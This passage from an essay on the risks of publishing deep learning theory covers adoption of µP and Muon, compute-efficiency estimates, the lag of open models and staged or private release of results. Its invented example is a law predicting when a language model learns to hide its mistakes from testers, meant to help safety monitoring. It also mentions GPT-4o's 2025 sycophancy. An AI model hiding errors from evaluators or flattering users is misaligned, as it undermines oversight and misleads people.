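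That reply was reasonable at the time but looks weaker now. Mamba, a state space model from late 2023 whose design draws on H3, has since been used in large hybrid models such as AI21's Jamba and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, so H3 belongs to a line of work that did hold up at scale. It is unclear how much that work depended on induction heads, because state space models for text already existed and their designers had other reasons to want to process long inputs with less compute. Anthropic's study may have saved them some months of looking for the weakness, or no time at all.

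The researcher who made that reply did not think it was safe to publish everything, because the rare theory result that does carry over to large models could have a very large effect.

A third participant argued that because Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, most of the easy applications were likely to be in capabilities, which are easier to improve than alignment and attract more people. The participant recommended studying something narrower, such as how a model represents its values, where any application would probably be for alignment. Critics answered that general research can uncover problems nobody knew to look for. The advice comes too late for someone who already has a general result, but it does suggest publishing only the findings that bear on a particular safety problem.

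### Results that builders have not visibly used

No developer has reported using singular learning theory to train a production model. The work in *Patterning* on choosing training data is closer to something a developer could use, but it is still research.

The Meta and ByteDance papers on the edge of stability, described earlier, are near exceptions. Companies evidently find the subject worth funding, though neither paper reports that a product team adopted the result. Engineers were also using warmup long before anyone could explain it through curvature. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied how the phenomenon changes under Muon in models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, but Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon before the paper appeared.

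Safety uses are just as hard to find for most of these results. µP could help safety researchers indirectly by making small models better stand-ins for large ones, but none of the adopters mentioned above used it for that. One alignment researcher argues that simple models of how networks pack many features into few dimensions have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. The researcher's evidence is that at least one frontier lab has an interpretability method in production that was derived from these simple models.

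### Two general views of theory's influence

Simon and colleagues, who want more people to work on theory, concede that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They say engineers found most current methods by trial and error. But they list growing uses for theory, such as allocating compute with scaling laws, transferring settings with µP, designing optimisers, and tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. They call these "local theories" because each helps with one part of training without explaining the whole model.

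The traced cases mostly support this. The two theories that companies adopted each replaced one component of an existing training process and came with code that engineers could test on a small model in an afternoon. Singular learning theory has a broader aim and offers no comparable component. As a rough guide for theorists, a result that amounts to a new setting or a replacement for an existing routine is much more likely to reach a large model soon than one that explains why training works.

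Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a more positive view of analysis. Besides H3, Potts cites a 2013 method for finding which parts of an image a network responds to, which helped its inventors build a leading image classifier. Potts also argues that sustained study of attention led to many fundamental improvements. For example, researchers found out why early ways of encoding word order failed on long texts, a problem that simply training larger models would not have fixed. They replaced those encodings, which helped make today's long inputs possible.

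This shows that understanding can lead to lasting gains, but Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis guided by intuition. Engineers do that kind of analysis whenever they debug a model. The examples therefore don't show that formal theory, or the interpretability work that safety researchers publish, caused many of the improvements.

Potts is much less confident about safety, and thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped. If Potts is right on both points, published interpretability research has so far produced more clear benefits for capabilities than for safety, although the safety benefits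 may take longer to appear.

### What tracing misses

Tracing a theory result into a model depends on what the company discloses, and the companies with the most capable models disclose little. DeepSeek's use of Muon is easy to confirm because DeepSeek published the algorithm, including which parts of the model it trained with AdamW instead. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm which optimizer GPT-4 used. The list of known users is therefore little evidence of how many useful theory results closed labs have adopted.

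Even for open models, citations are an imperfect guide to which theory influenced the design. Researchers may cite a theory to make their design look principled when they found it by experiment. An engineer who picks up an idea from a talk or a former colleague may cite nothing. When Yang and colleagues worked with OpenAI on µP, the most important transfer of knowledge happened through the collaboration.

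Failures leave even less of a record. Labs have little reason to write up proposals that didn't help, so this section includes its cases partly because they succeeded. Wen and colleagues offer rare evidence about the rest. They list ten optimisers whose inventors claimed speedups of between 1.4 and 3 times over AdamW. In September 2025, the only notable adoption they knew of in a large production model was Kimi K2's use of Muon. One in ten is still a generous estimate of the success rate for theory as a whole, because all ten optimisers came with working code and a measured gain, which most theory papers lack.

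These two gaps distort the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose theorists publish 100 results, closed labs use six of them, and open developers use and report two of those six. Someone tracing famous successes would find the two and might conclude that theory usually matters, because they would not see the 94 unused results. If they instead counted reported uses across all 100 results, they would estimate a rate of 2% when the true rate was 6%.

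## Measurements of efficiency gains and of how long secrets last

Tracing individual results into large models doesn't show how much of the total progress they caused. Some researchers have instead estimated how much compute efficiency has improved overall, then divided the gain among its causes. The harm from publishing also depends on how soon the labs would have found a result anyway. Open models and cases where two companies made the same discovery independently give some evidence about this.

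### How researchers measure compute efficiency

Researchers compare two training methods by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 40, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measures efficiency gains by fitting a trend to published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from DeepMind's formula for the loss and assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective every year, so that a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

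Ho and colleagues extended this trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but the total is very sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 210-fold, and halving every 5 months gives about 3 million-fold. They noted that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and that some innovations may help only large models.

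They also found that better methods accounted for 5% to 40% of the improvement in performance, less than larger training runs did. The transformer produced roughly a sevenfold gain in efficiency, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. But this approach can't measure most individual innovations or separate better data from better ways of using data.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

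In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped out individual components of a small transformer and measured how much more compute the model then needed, a method called ablation. They tested the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the encoding of word order and two other components. Each changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice among the schedules they compared made almost no difference.

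The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate estimates implied that an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017, would need 21.7 times as much compute as a modern transformer. The measured figure was 7.9 times.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. In contrast, transformers with and without the newer components improved at nearly the same rate, so those components seem to be worth about as much in a large model as in a small one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives these totals:

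| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's scaling recipe | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. For example, two tenfold gains in a row make a hundredfold gain, and each should count as half of the total.

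The 352 is the least certain number, because it comes from extending a curve to runs with many thousands of times more compute, and a small error in the LSTM's slope would change it a lot. The second row assumes that companies had been following OpenAI's recipe, which isn't certain for many models. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data may explain part of that difference, but one of the paper's coauthors has since stressed that they don't claim data explains the whole difference, and that their gains are in loss, not in performance on tests.

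One of the two large changes was a scaling law, so quantitative work on training has produced at least one of the rare large gains. The scaling law mainly benefited the developers with the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10^16 operations, all the progress in methods might amount to only a twentyfold gain. Publishing a result whose benefit grows with scale therefore helps frontier labs much more than it helps a safety researcher who trains small models.

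The measured speed of progress also depends on which design the new models are compared with. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Compared with an LSTM, such models appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant twofold, with no yearly gain. Estimates of three- to fourfold annual growth in efficiency, like those used earlier to calculate acceleration, may therefore include progress that came from buying more chips. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, in which case their own figures would contain little of this distortion.

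### Data compared with models

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but they cite Patel and Han's experiment from September 2026 as a sign that newer datasets could matter more. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included new optimisers, starting weights and ways of encoding word order. The first dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last drew on a copy of much of the web, filtered with a classifier trained to recognise useful text.

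Patel and Han trained models with combinations of old and new recipes and data, using up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Between 2019 and 2025, better data raised compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 (about 51% a year), and better models raised it by a factor of 3.7 (about 24% a year).

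Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han measured the new data and new models together, the gain was 57% a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. The savings overlapped, as they had in the ablations, even though data and models contributed almost independently to the test scores.

The exact ratio between data and models may not hold for frontier models. DeepSeek-V3 used about 300,000 times more compute than the largest of these runs. A small model has little capacity to spare, so poor text harms it more than it harms a large model, which can learn from good and bad text together. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times.

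The tests also favour some kinds of data. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and program code, did much worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based dataset, probably because the tests mostly concern ordinary English prose. GPT-NeoX, one of the later model recipes, scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget although it had a lower loss on a common dataset. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, so some recipes might have done better with more tuning.

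### What this leaves for theory

Most deep learning theory concerns the model side, such as optimisers, learning rates and starting weights. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, the whole 3.7-fold gain is equivalent to just under seven months of growth. If theory was responsible for a tenth of that gain on a logarithmic scale, it made training 1.14 times as efficient. Six years of publications would then have contributed about three weeks of growth.

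That is probably too low, because efficiency at small scale leaves out much of theory's value. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible. As models and computing clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish and memory can run out, and many innovations solved these problems without saving any compute in a small run. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that better normalisation (keeping signals inside the network at a steady size) saves only a modest amount of compute but makes training more reliable. µP and the theory of the edge of stability both concern the settings that keep a large run from diverging, so they should be useful mostly at sizes that neither experiment reached.

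If data is the larger source of progress, theory about data may need more caution than theory about optimisers. A law that developers could use to choose which text to keep would apply to the part of training where they have gained most. *Patterning*, which connects training data to the structures inside a model, is closer to such a law than anything in the theory of learning rates.

None of these studies separates academic from industrial research or isolates the contribution of theory. A rough tally of the table above favours industry, because researchers at Google introduced the transformer and DeepMind corrected the scaling recipe. University researchers contributed much to some of the smaller changes, such as Adam. Credit is hard to assign even for the transformer, the biggest change, because its central mechanism, attention, came into machine translation through a 2014 paper by researchers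 based mainly at the University of Montreal. If Google's researchers needed that paper, academia deserves a share of the 352-fold gain, but nobody has measured how large a share.

### How long closed companies stay ahead

There is no direct measurement of how long labs take to rediscover a withheld result, but the lead of closed companies over developers who release their models' weights gives a rough idea of how long private methods keep their value. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on average. Other measures give different answers:

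| What the comparison measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, first months of 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (a different index) | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks, undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, undated | 8 to 10 months |

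The October 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the cybersecurity figure from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The December figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which Raschka (2026) looks up when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The last two figures are from *How far behind are open models?* Open models may score better on public benchmarks because their developers can tune them to those tests, so private benchmarks are probably the better guide to real ability.

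The measured lag depends on the index used, even for a single model. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when it came out in July 2026. On Epoch AI's scores, the first closed model to do at least as well was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days before Kimi K3.

The best-known example of a single method kept private is OpenAI's technique for training models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and did not publish its training method. After 130 days, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained its training method.

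GPT-4 seems to have had a much longer lead. The first open model to reach its level in Epoch AI's data was Meta's Llama 3.1, 16 months later. But closed models had improved little in the meantime, and by Raschka's count Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed model it matched. A secret can also last longer than the advantage it gave, since OpenAI has still not published GPT-4's size or training method.

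Lack of compute could explain the whole gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that used the same methods with a tenth of the compute would be a year behind, which is longer than the measured gap. This comparison is loose because a company's total spending isn't the same as the compute in one training run. Followers also catch up by hiring people who know the leaders' methods and by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation passes on abilities without revealing the method behind them.

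The real gap may also be longer than the measured one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging all past models on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era.

Once OpenAI had released o1-preview, other developers knew that its method existed and roughly what it achieved. A lab has no such hint about a theorist's unpublished theorem, so it may take much longer to start looking. However, the lab has far more staff and compute than the open developers had, which would tend to speed up rediscovery.

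### A private lead in training efficiency

Magic, a small company developing coding agents, reported a much larger private advantage in September 2026. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that matches the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic was describing its own work while recruiting staff, and it disclosed neither the sizes of its models nor the changes behind the gain.

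The multiple depends on the text and the rival model. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 48 on private program code, 45 on recent research papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is only 15 on the mathematics solutions. Magic's lead over Kimi K2 is 31 to 41 times on code and papers. Magic also estimates that the newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which would make its lead over K3 about 12 to 16 times.

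Despite its lower loss, Magic's model did not match the best models on difficult problems. After a short period of reinforcement learning, it solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, about the same as Kimi K3 (75%) and well below GPT-6 Astra (100%). The other developers had presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning.

Magic says that the gain came from tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. If thirty equal changes had multiplied together to give a tenfold gain, each would have improved efficiency by 8%, which is about 12 days of progress when efficiency grows tenfold a year. Withholding one of them would have delayed Magic very little.

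Magic also found that many ideas that improved very small models did not help large ones. To test a change, it trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would help at full scale. The list of changes that passed is probably worth more than any single idea on it, because a rival could read most of the ideas in public papers but would have to repeat the tests.

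In late 2024, Magic's recipe was well behind those that DeepSeek, Moonshot and NVIDIA have since used. Magic reports that it overtook all three in under two years, so a determined competitor could perhaps overtake Magic as quickly. The claim is three months old, so it is too early to say how long the lead will last.

### The same proofs from two companies

Two results in theoretical computer science show how short a lead can be. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. According to Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of its internal models had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input, so at least one rival would have had the result even if OpenAI had kept its own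 private.

On 23 November, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. One company may have finished its proof earlier and released it when the other did, so the shared date doesn't show that they made the discovery on the same day. In December, the two companies both reported weaknesses in encryption, a third case of separate discovery.

A lab would probably take longer to rediscover an obscure theorem about training than these cases suggest. Both proofs answered questions that experts had already stated precisely and knew to be important, so two companies that wanted to show what their models could do were likely to try the same ones. A lab can't give a model a question that no one has thought to ask. Many results in singular learning theory answer such questions, since the hard part was deciding which quantity to define.

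Proving theorems also suits AI systems because a model can make thousands of attempts to prove VP ≠ VNP and check whether any of them succeeded. Claims about how large models train are much harder to check.

There is also a selection effect. Outsiders learn that two companies made the same discovery only if both announce it, and companies are more likely to announce a famous proof than a better learning-rate schedule. Outsiders would probably never learn whether a lab had privately found the same training law as an academic. We therefore can't use the published coincidences to estimate how often labs rediscover less famous results.

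### When AI models lead the research

The labs' models now do some of the research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of research that Claude leads is a stricter measure than the share of code it writes, which Anthropic put at over 90% for September.

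If the amount of work that people lead has stayed constant, a 26% share for Claude means the company does about 1.35 times as much research as it would without Claude. A result that would have taken the company 12 months to rediscover now takes about 9. With a 90% share, the company would do ten times as much research and rediscover the result in just over a month. Secrets may therefore keep most of their value for a while and then lose it quickly.

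Automation would also make labs more likely to use a published theorem in a large model, and to use it sooner. Labs have more ideas than they can test, so they ignore most theory papers. An AI agent could read every new paper, write the code and try the idea on a few small models. Many past improvements in data came from trying different filters and measuring the results, which agents could do at scale.

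These effects pull in opposite directions. Take a threefold efficiency gain, worth 5.7 months as before, and cap that figure at the time a lab would need to rediscover it:

| Stage of automation (invented numbers) | Time to rediscovery | Chance that labs use the published result | Expected acceleration from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lead nearly all research | 24 months | 20% | 1.1 months |
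| Agents test most published ideas | 3 months | 60% | 1.8 months |
| Agents also rediscover results very quickly | 1 month | 60% | 0.6 months |

With these numbers, publication does the most harm in the middle stage, when agents can exploit published ideas but can't yet find most of them on their own. That stage could last longer for an obscure result, because agents would test it as soon as it was published but might not look for it otherwise.

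The table assumes a constant pace of progress, although Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster. A shortage of compute could limit any speed-up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if better algorithms help only at larger scales, even a sudden, large improvement in them can't bring unlimited gains until companies have enough compute to use them. A lab that already has more good ideas than it can test in large training runs gains little from learning another.

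Safety researchers can use agents too. If they need six months to turn a theorem into a working monitor, and agents halve that time, the benefit of publication arrives three months earlier. But testing a monitor on a frontier model requires access to the model and the compute to run it, and the labs have far more of both.

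## How staged release and private circulation could work for a theorem or a law

A researcher who decides against publishing everything at once still has to choose what to release, when and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) treat these as separate choices in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They add that researchers already promote some papers much more than others, so how much to publicize a paper is also a choice. A theorist can stage a release only by dividing up the paper, whereas OpenAI could release GPT-2 one model size at a time.

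### An invented law with two uses

Suppose a theorist finds a law that predicts when a language model will learn to hide its mistakes from the people testing it. Add up the learning rates of all the training steps so far and call the total S. The behaviour forms when

S = c × N^0.25

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant, which the theorist measured as 0.2. At a steady learning rate of 0.001, each step adds 0.001 to S:

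| Parameters | S when the behaviour forms | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 20,000 |
| 1.6 billion | 40 | 40,000 |
| 1 trillion | 200 | 200,000 |

A safety team could use the law to test a model just before and just after the critical step to see what changed. But the derivation also implies that training goes fastest if the learning rate stays high until that step and then falls. In the theorist's small runs, this schedule reached the same loss with a sixth less compute, an efficiency gain of 20%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gain would put a lab 29 days ahead. With a 20% chance that the labs lack the schedule and would use it, the expected acceleration is about six days.

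### What to hold back

The theorist could leave out any of five parts of the paper:

| Part | How easily a skilled reader could rebuild it | Who would miss it most |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Days to years, though it helps to know that the statement is true | Safety researchers, who need to know when the law applies |
| Code | A few days, from a good description | Small groups |
| Tuned constants | One or two small training runs, given the formula | Small groups |
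| Evidence at scale | Several large runs, which few groups outside the labs can afford | Labs choosing what to test, and safety researchers deciding what to trust |
| Suggested application | Minutes for someone who thinks of it | Labs |

Withholding the constant c achieves very little. A reader who has the formula can train one model with 100 million parameters, see the behaviour appear at step 20,000, and work out that c is 20 divided by 100.

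The schedule is a better candidate for leaving out. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term "attention hazard" for research that draws people's attention to a risky idea. If leaving out the schedule halves the chance that labs use it, the expected acceleration falls from six days to three, and a team building a monitor loses nothing. Some readers will still think of it, because trying different schedules is an obvious thing to do with a formula that adds up learning rates. The theorist could hide the sum by giving only the step number at a learning rate of 0.001, but then the law would be wrong for any run that varies the rate, as nearly all real runs do.

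The theorist could also share predictions without publishing the law. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, suggests that researchers can sometimes let people use a system through an interface without revealing how it works. An interface would not protect a formula this simple. If a website predicted that the behaviour would form at step 20,000 in one model and step 40,000 in a model 16 times larger, a visitor could infer the exponent of 0.25 from those two answers. The theorist could reveal less by publishing only broad ranges, such as steps 15,000 to 30,000 for the smaller model and 25,000 to 60,000 for the larger one. These ranges fit any exponent from 0 to 0.5. Safety researchers would have to test more checkpoints, but they would still know roughly where to look.

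Partial release can go wrong if the author misjudges which parts are safe. Ovadya and Whittlestone call one version of this the composition problem, in which two papers that seem harmless on their own become dangerous together. For example, another group might publish evidence that the learning rate should fall whenever a model acquires a new behaviour. Anyone who read both papers would then have a rough version of the schedule.

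### When to release the rest

Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to time a release: setting a date, reassessing the risk at regular intervals, waiting for some outside event, or releasing more in stages. For the invented law, a date makes sense if a safety team needs, say, four months to build its monitor, and it also keeps the delay from growing by default. Waiting for an event is harder, because the most important event is a lab finding the law privately, and the author would probably never hear about it.

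Releasing the law in stages would let the theorist find out whether safety teams will use it. If the warning windows have been public for four months and no safety team has tested a model inside them, the theorist probably overestimated the safety benefit, and there is little reason to publish the rest. If several teams are using the windows and asking for the exact formula, the case for publishing it is much stronger.

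Different forms of release would give the two groups quite different things:

| Form of release | Safety researchers | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper, widely promoted | Everything, plus criticism from many readers | The law and the schedule, immediately |
| Paper without the schedule, little publicity | The law and its evidence | The law, and the schedule if someone thinks of it |
| Warning windows only | A rough idea of when to test | A hint that a law exists |
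| Full paper after four months | A head start for the chosen team, a wait for everyone else | Everything, four months later |
| Private circulation | Everything for members, nothing for others | Nothing, unless it leaks or a lab employee is a member |

Modest publicity gives little protection if the labs' AI agents read every new paper.

An author who delays publication can also lose credit for the discovery. Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string calculated from the file. Nobody can recover the paper from the hash, but once the author releases the paper, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the author had the paper earlier. The author should hash the whole paper with some random text added, because a rival could otherwise discover a short formula by hashing likely candidates. Partnership on AI also suggests asking a journal or conference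 to accept a paper but delay its publication, and keeping a log of delayed papers to show to employers. That would matter most to a young researcher whose next job depends on publications.

### Running a private group

Choosing members is awkward. Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be working on a defence, that checking such claims takes time, and that turning people away may lead to accusations of gatekeeping. It is also hard to look for suitable people without revealing that there is something to find. A theorist can avoid some of these problems by choosing people for particular jobs, perhaps one to check the proof, one to repeat the training runs and three to build the monitor. Each should hear only the general topic before agreeing to the terms, so that someone already working on the same problem can decline and stay free to publish their own version.

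Partnership on AI's sample terms require recipients to use the material only for stated purposes, not to pass it on without permission, and to consult the original team before releasing anything. Here, the stated purpose would be building and testing the monitor. Members would promise not to use the schedule in their own training runs, much as Soares wanted members of a private network to promise not to advance capabilities. A written list of who knows the law, like those Conjecture keeps for its secret projects, would make a leak easier to trace. The agreement also needs an end date, or members could still be keeping the secret years after the labs had found the law themselves.

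Some members will change jobs. If 15% do so each year (an invented rate), a group of twelve should expect about three to move within two years. A member who joins a lab's pretraining team can keep a promise not to mention the schedule, but will still know it when colleagues ask which of two schedules looks better. The agreement could require members to tell the group before they start such a job, so the group can decide whether to publish earlier.

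The group should also decide in advance what to do about a leak. Once a leak has given one lab the law, continued secrecy mostly protects that lab's advantage and keeps the warning from safety researchers elsewhere. In most cases it would then be better to publish the law straight away.

Members may disagree about whether to extend the delay, so a reasonable rule is to publish on the agreed date unless a majority votes to extend it. This is a compromise between giving every member a veto and letting any one of them publish alone. An outsider whom everyone accepted at the start could decide whether a member has broken the terms. In practice the main penalty would be a damaged reputation, because a lawsuit would draw attention to the secret.

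The main drawback of a private group is probably the loss of outside criticism. If each careful reader has a 5% chance of noticing a serious flaw, five members have a 23% chance of finding it, while a hundred readers have a chance above 99%. A flaw in the invented law could be dangerous. If the true exponent were 0.30 instead of 0.25, the formula would still be right for the model with 100 million parameters, but the behaviour would form in the trillion-parameter model at about step 317,000, not 200,000. A safety team that tested the larger model around step 200,000 and found nothing might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

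An AI model can supply some of the missing criticism by looking for mistakes in the draft, but sending the draft to a frontier lab's model puts the text on that company's servers. An open model can run on the theorist's own computer instead.

### Including a frontier lab's safety team

The invented law is most useful for the largest models, and only the labs can test those during training. A private group that excludes all lab employees could develop the monitor on small models but couldn't use it on the largest ones.

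A lab's safety team would have to get checkpoints from the colleagues who run training. If it asked for extra ones around step 40,000 in one run and step 80,000 in a model 16 times larger, those colleagues could work out the exponent. The team could instead ask for evenly spaced checkpoints throughout every run and test the relevant ones privately. This takes more storage but doesn't reveal the exponent.

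The team's members would also have a conflict of interest, because they would know how to cut their employer's training compute by a sixth. Their contracts may require them to share useful discoveries with the company, and their personal promises may not bind it. Written terms from someone with authority over both safety and pretraining would be safer, but that person would then have to know that a valuable secret exists. If the company won't agree, the theorist can give its safety team only the warning windows for the model sizes the company trains.

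Admitting only one lab creates another problem: if the schedule spreads inside that company, the company gains an advantage over its rivals. Admitting safety teams from several labs would reduce this imbalance, but would also give the schedule more ways to reach a pretraining team.

### Review before publication

A theorist without a private group can still get advice from formal review. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report in their papers what the work adds, why they did it, what consequences it could have and how much compute it took, and should make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues. Research leaders should review those consequences early in a project and praise people who identify harms. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should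 set up a separate process in which experts from several fields decide what to do about risky papers. Those experts could recommend redaction, staged release or access for selected people.

These recommendations suit applied work better than theory. In a footnote, Partnership on AI gives a new gradient descent technique as an example of research so far from applications that its possible consequences are too numerous to work through. A faster optimiser could help train almost anything, so its possible misuses are too numerous to work through. The consequence that matters here, cheaper training of every kind, is much easier to identify. Reviewers would still struggle to estimate how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive, because they don't know which methods the labs already have.

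Conference rules have a similar gap. NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. Under the checklist's 2025 guidelines, authors still didn't have to point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. An author could follow that guidance without considering acceleration.

Submitting a paper also releases it to reviewers. Partnership on AI notes that many peer reviewers work in corporate AI labs, so a lab employee could read a paper before any risk panel had discussed it. An author worried about labs should therefore seek advice before submitting. A written discussion of possible harms can itself be an infohazard, and Partnership on AI suggests that reviewers could see the full discussion while the published paper includes a redacted version. For the invented law, the redacted part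 would be the paragraph about the schedule.

### US export rules

Keeping a result private can have legal consequences in the United States, because the Export Administration Regulations restrict sharing some technical information with foreigners. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the country can count as an export. Two exemptions cover most academic work.

One exemption from the US export regulations is for published information. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not apply to unclassified technology that is available to the public without limits on passing it on, for example on an open website. The exemption also covers a manuscript, formula or algorithm that an author sends to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted.

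The other exemption is for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national security reasons. The results are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, that result becomes subject to the regulations if they cover that kind of information.

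Open publication is therefore the simplest case. Sending a draft to a few academics four months before a fixed publication date also seems to fit the exemptions, as long as the author stays free to publish. Indefinite private circulation does not fit the exemption for published information, and an agreement that lets other members veto publication could remove the exemption for fundamental research. The effect of restrictions adopted purely for safety is less clear, because the definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security reasons, while the passage on keeping results restricted mentions no reasons.

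Whether an author who loses an exemption needs a licence depends on the information, the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The regulations define technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A theorem about simplified networks is hard to fit into that definition, while code and tuned constants for a training schedule fit more easily. The list of controlled items for a time included trained AI model weights, though not the mathematics of training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government removed that entry in November 2026. The invented law could therefore probably go to most recipients without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or organisations under sanctions.

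The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also amended the part of the regulations that contains both exemptions. Its summary concerns chips and data centres and mentions no change to either exemption, but an author who relies on them should check the current wording.

University researchers have to be especially careful about what they sign. Louisiana Tech University warns that research loses the export-control exemption for fundamental research if either the university or the lead researcher accepts restrictions on publishing it. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* adds that a contract clause barring foreign participants has the same effect, so a private group that admits only Americans to avoid export-control problems could create them. A theorist should talk to the university's export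 office before signing a confidentiality agreement, and should ask for an end date, because the exemption returns once all publication restrictions expire.
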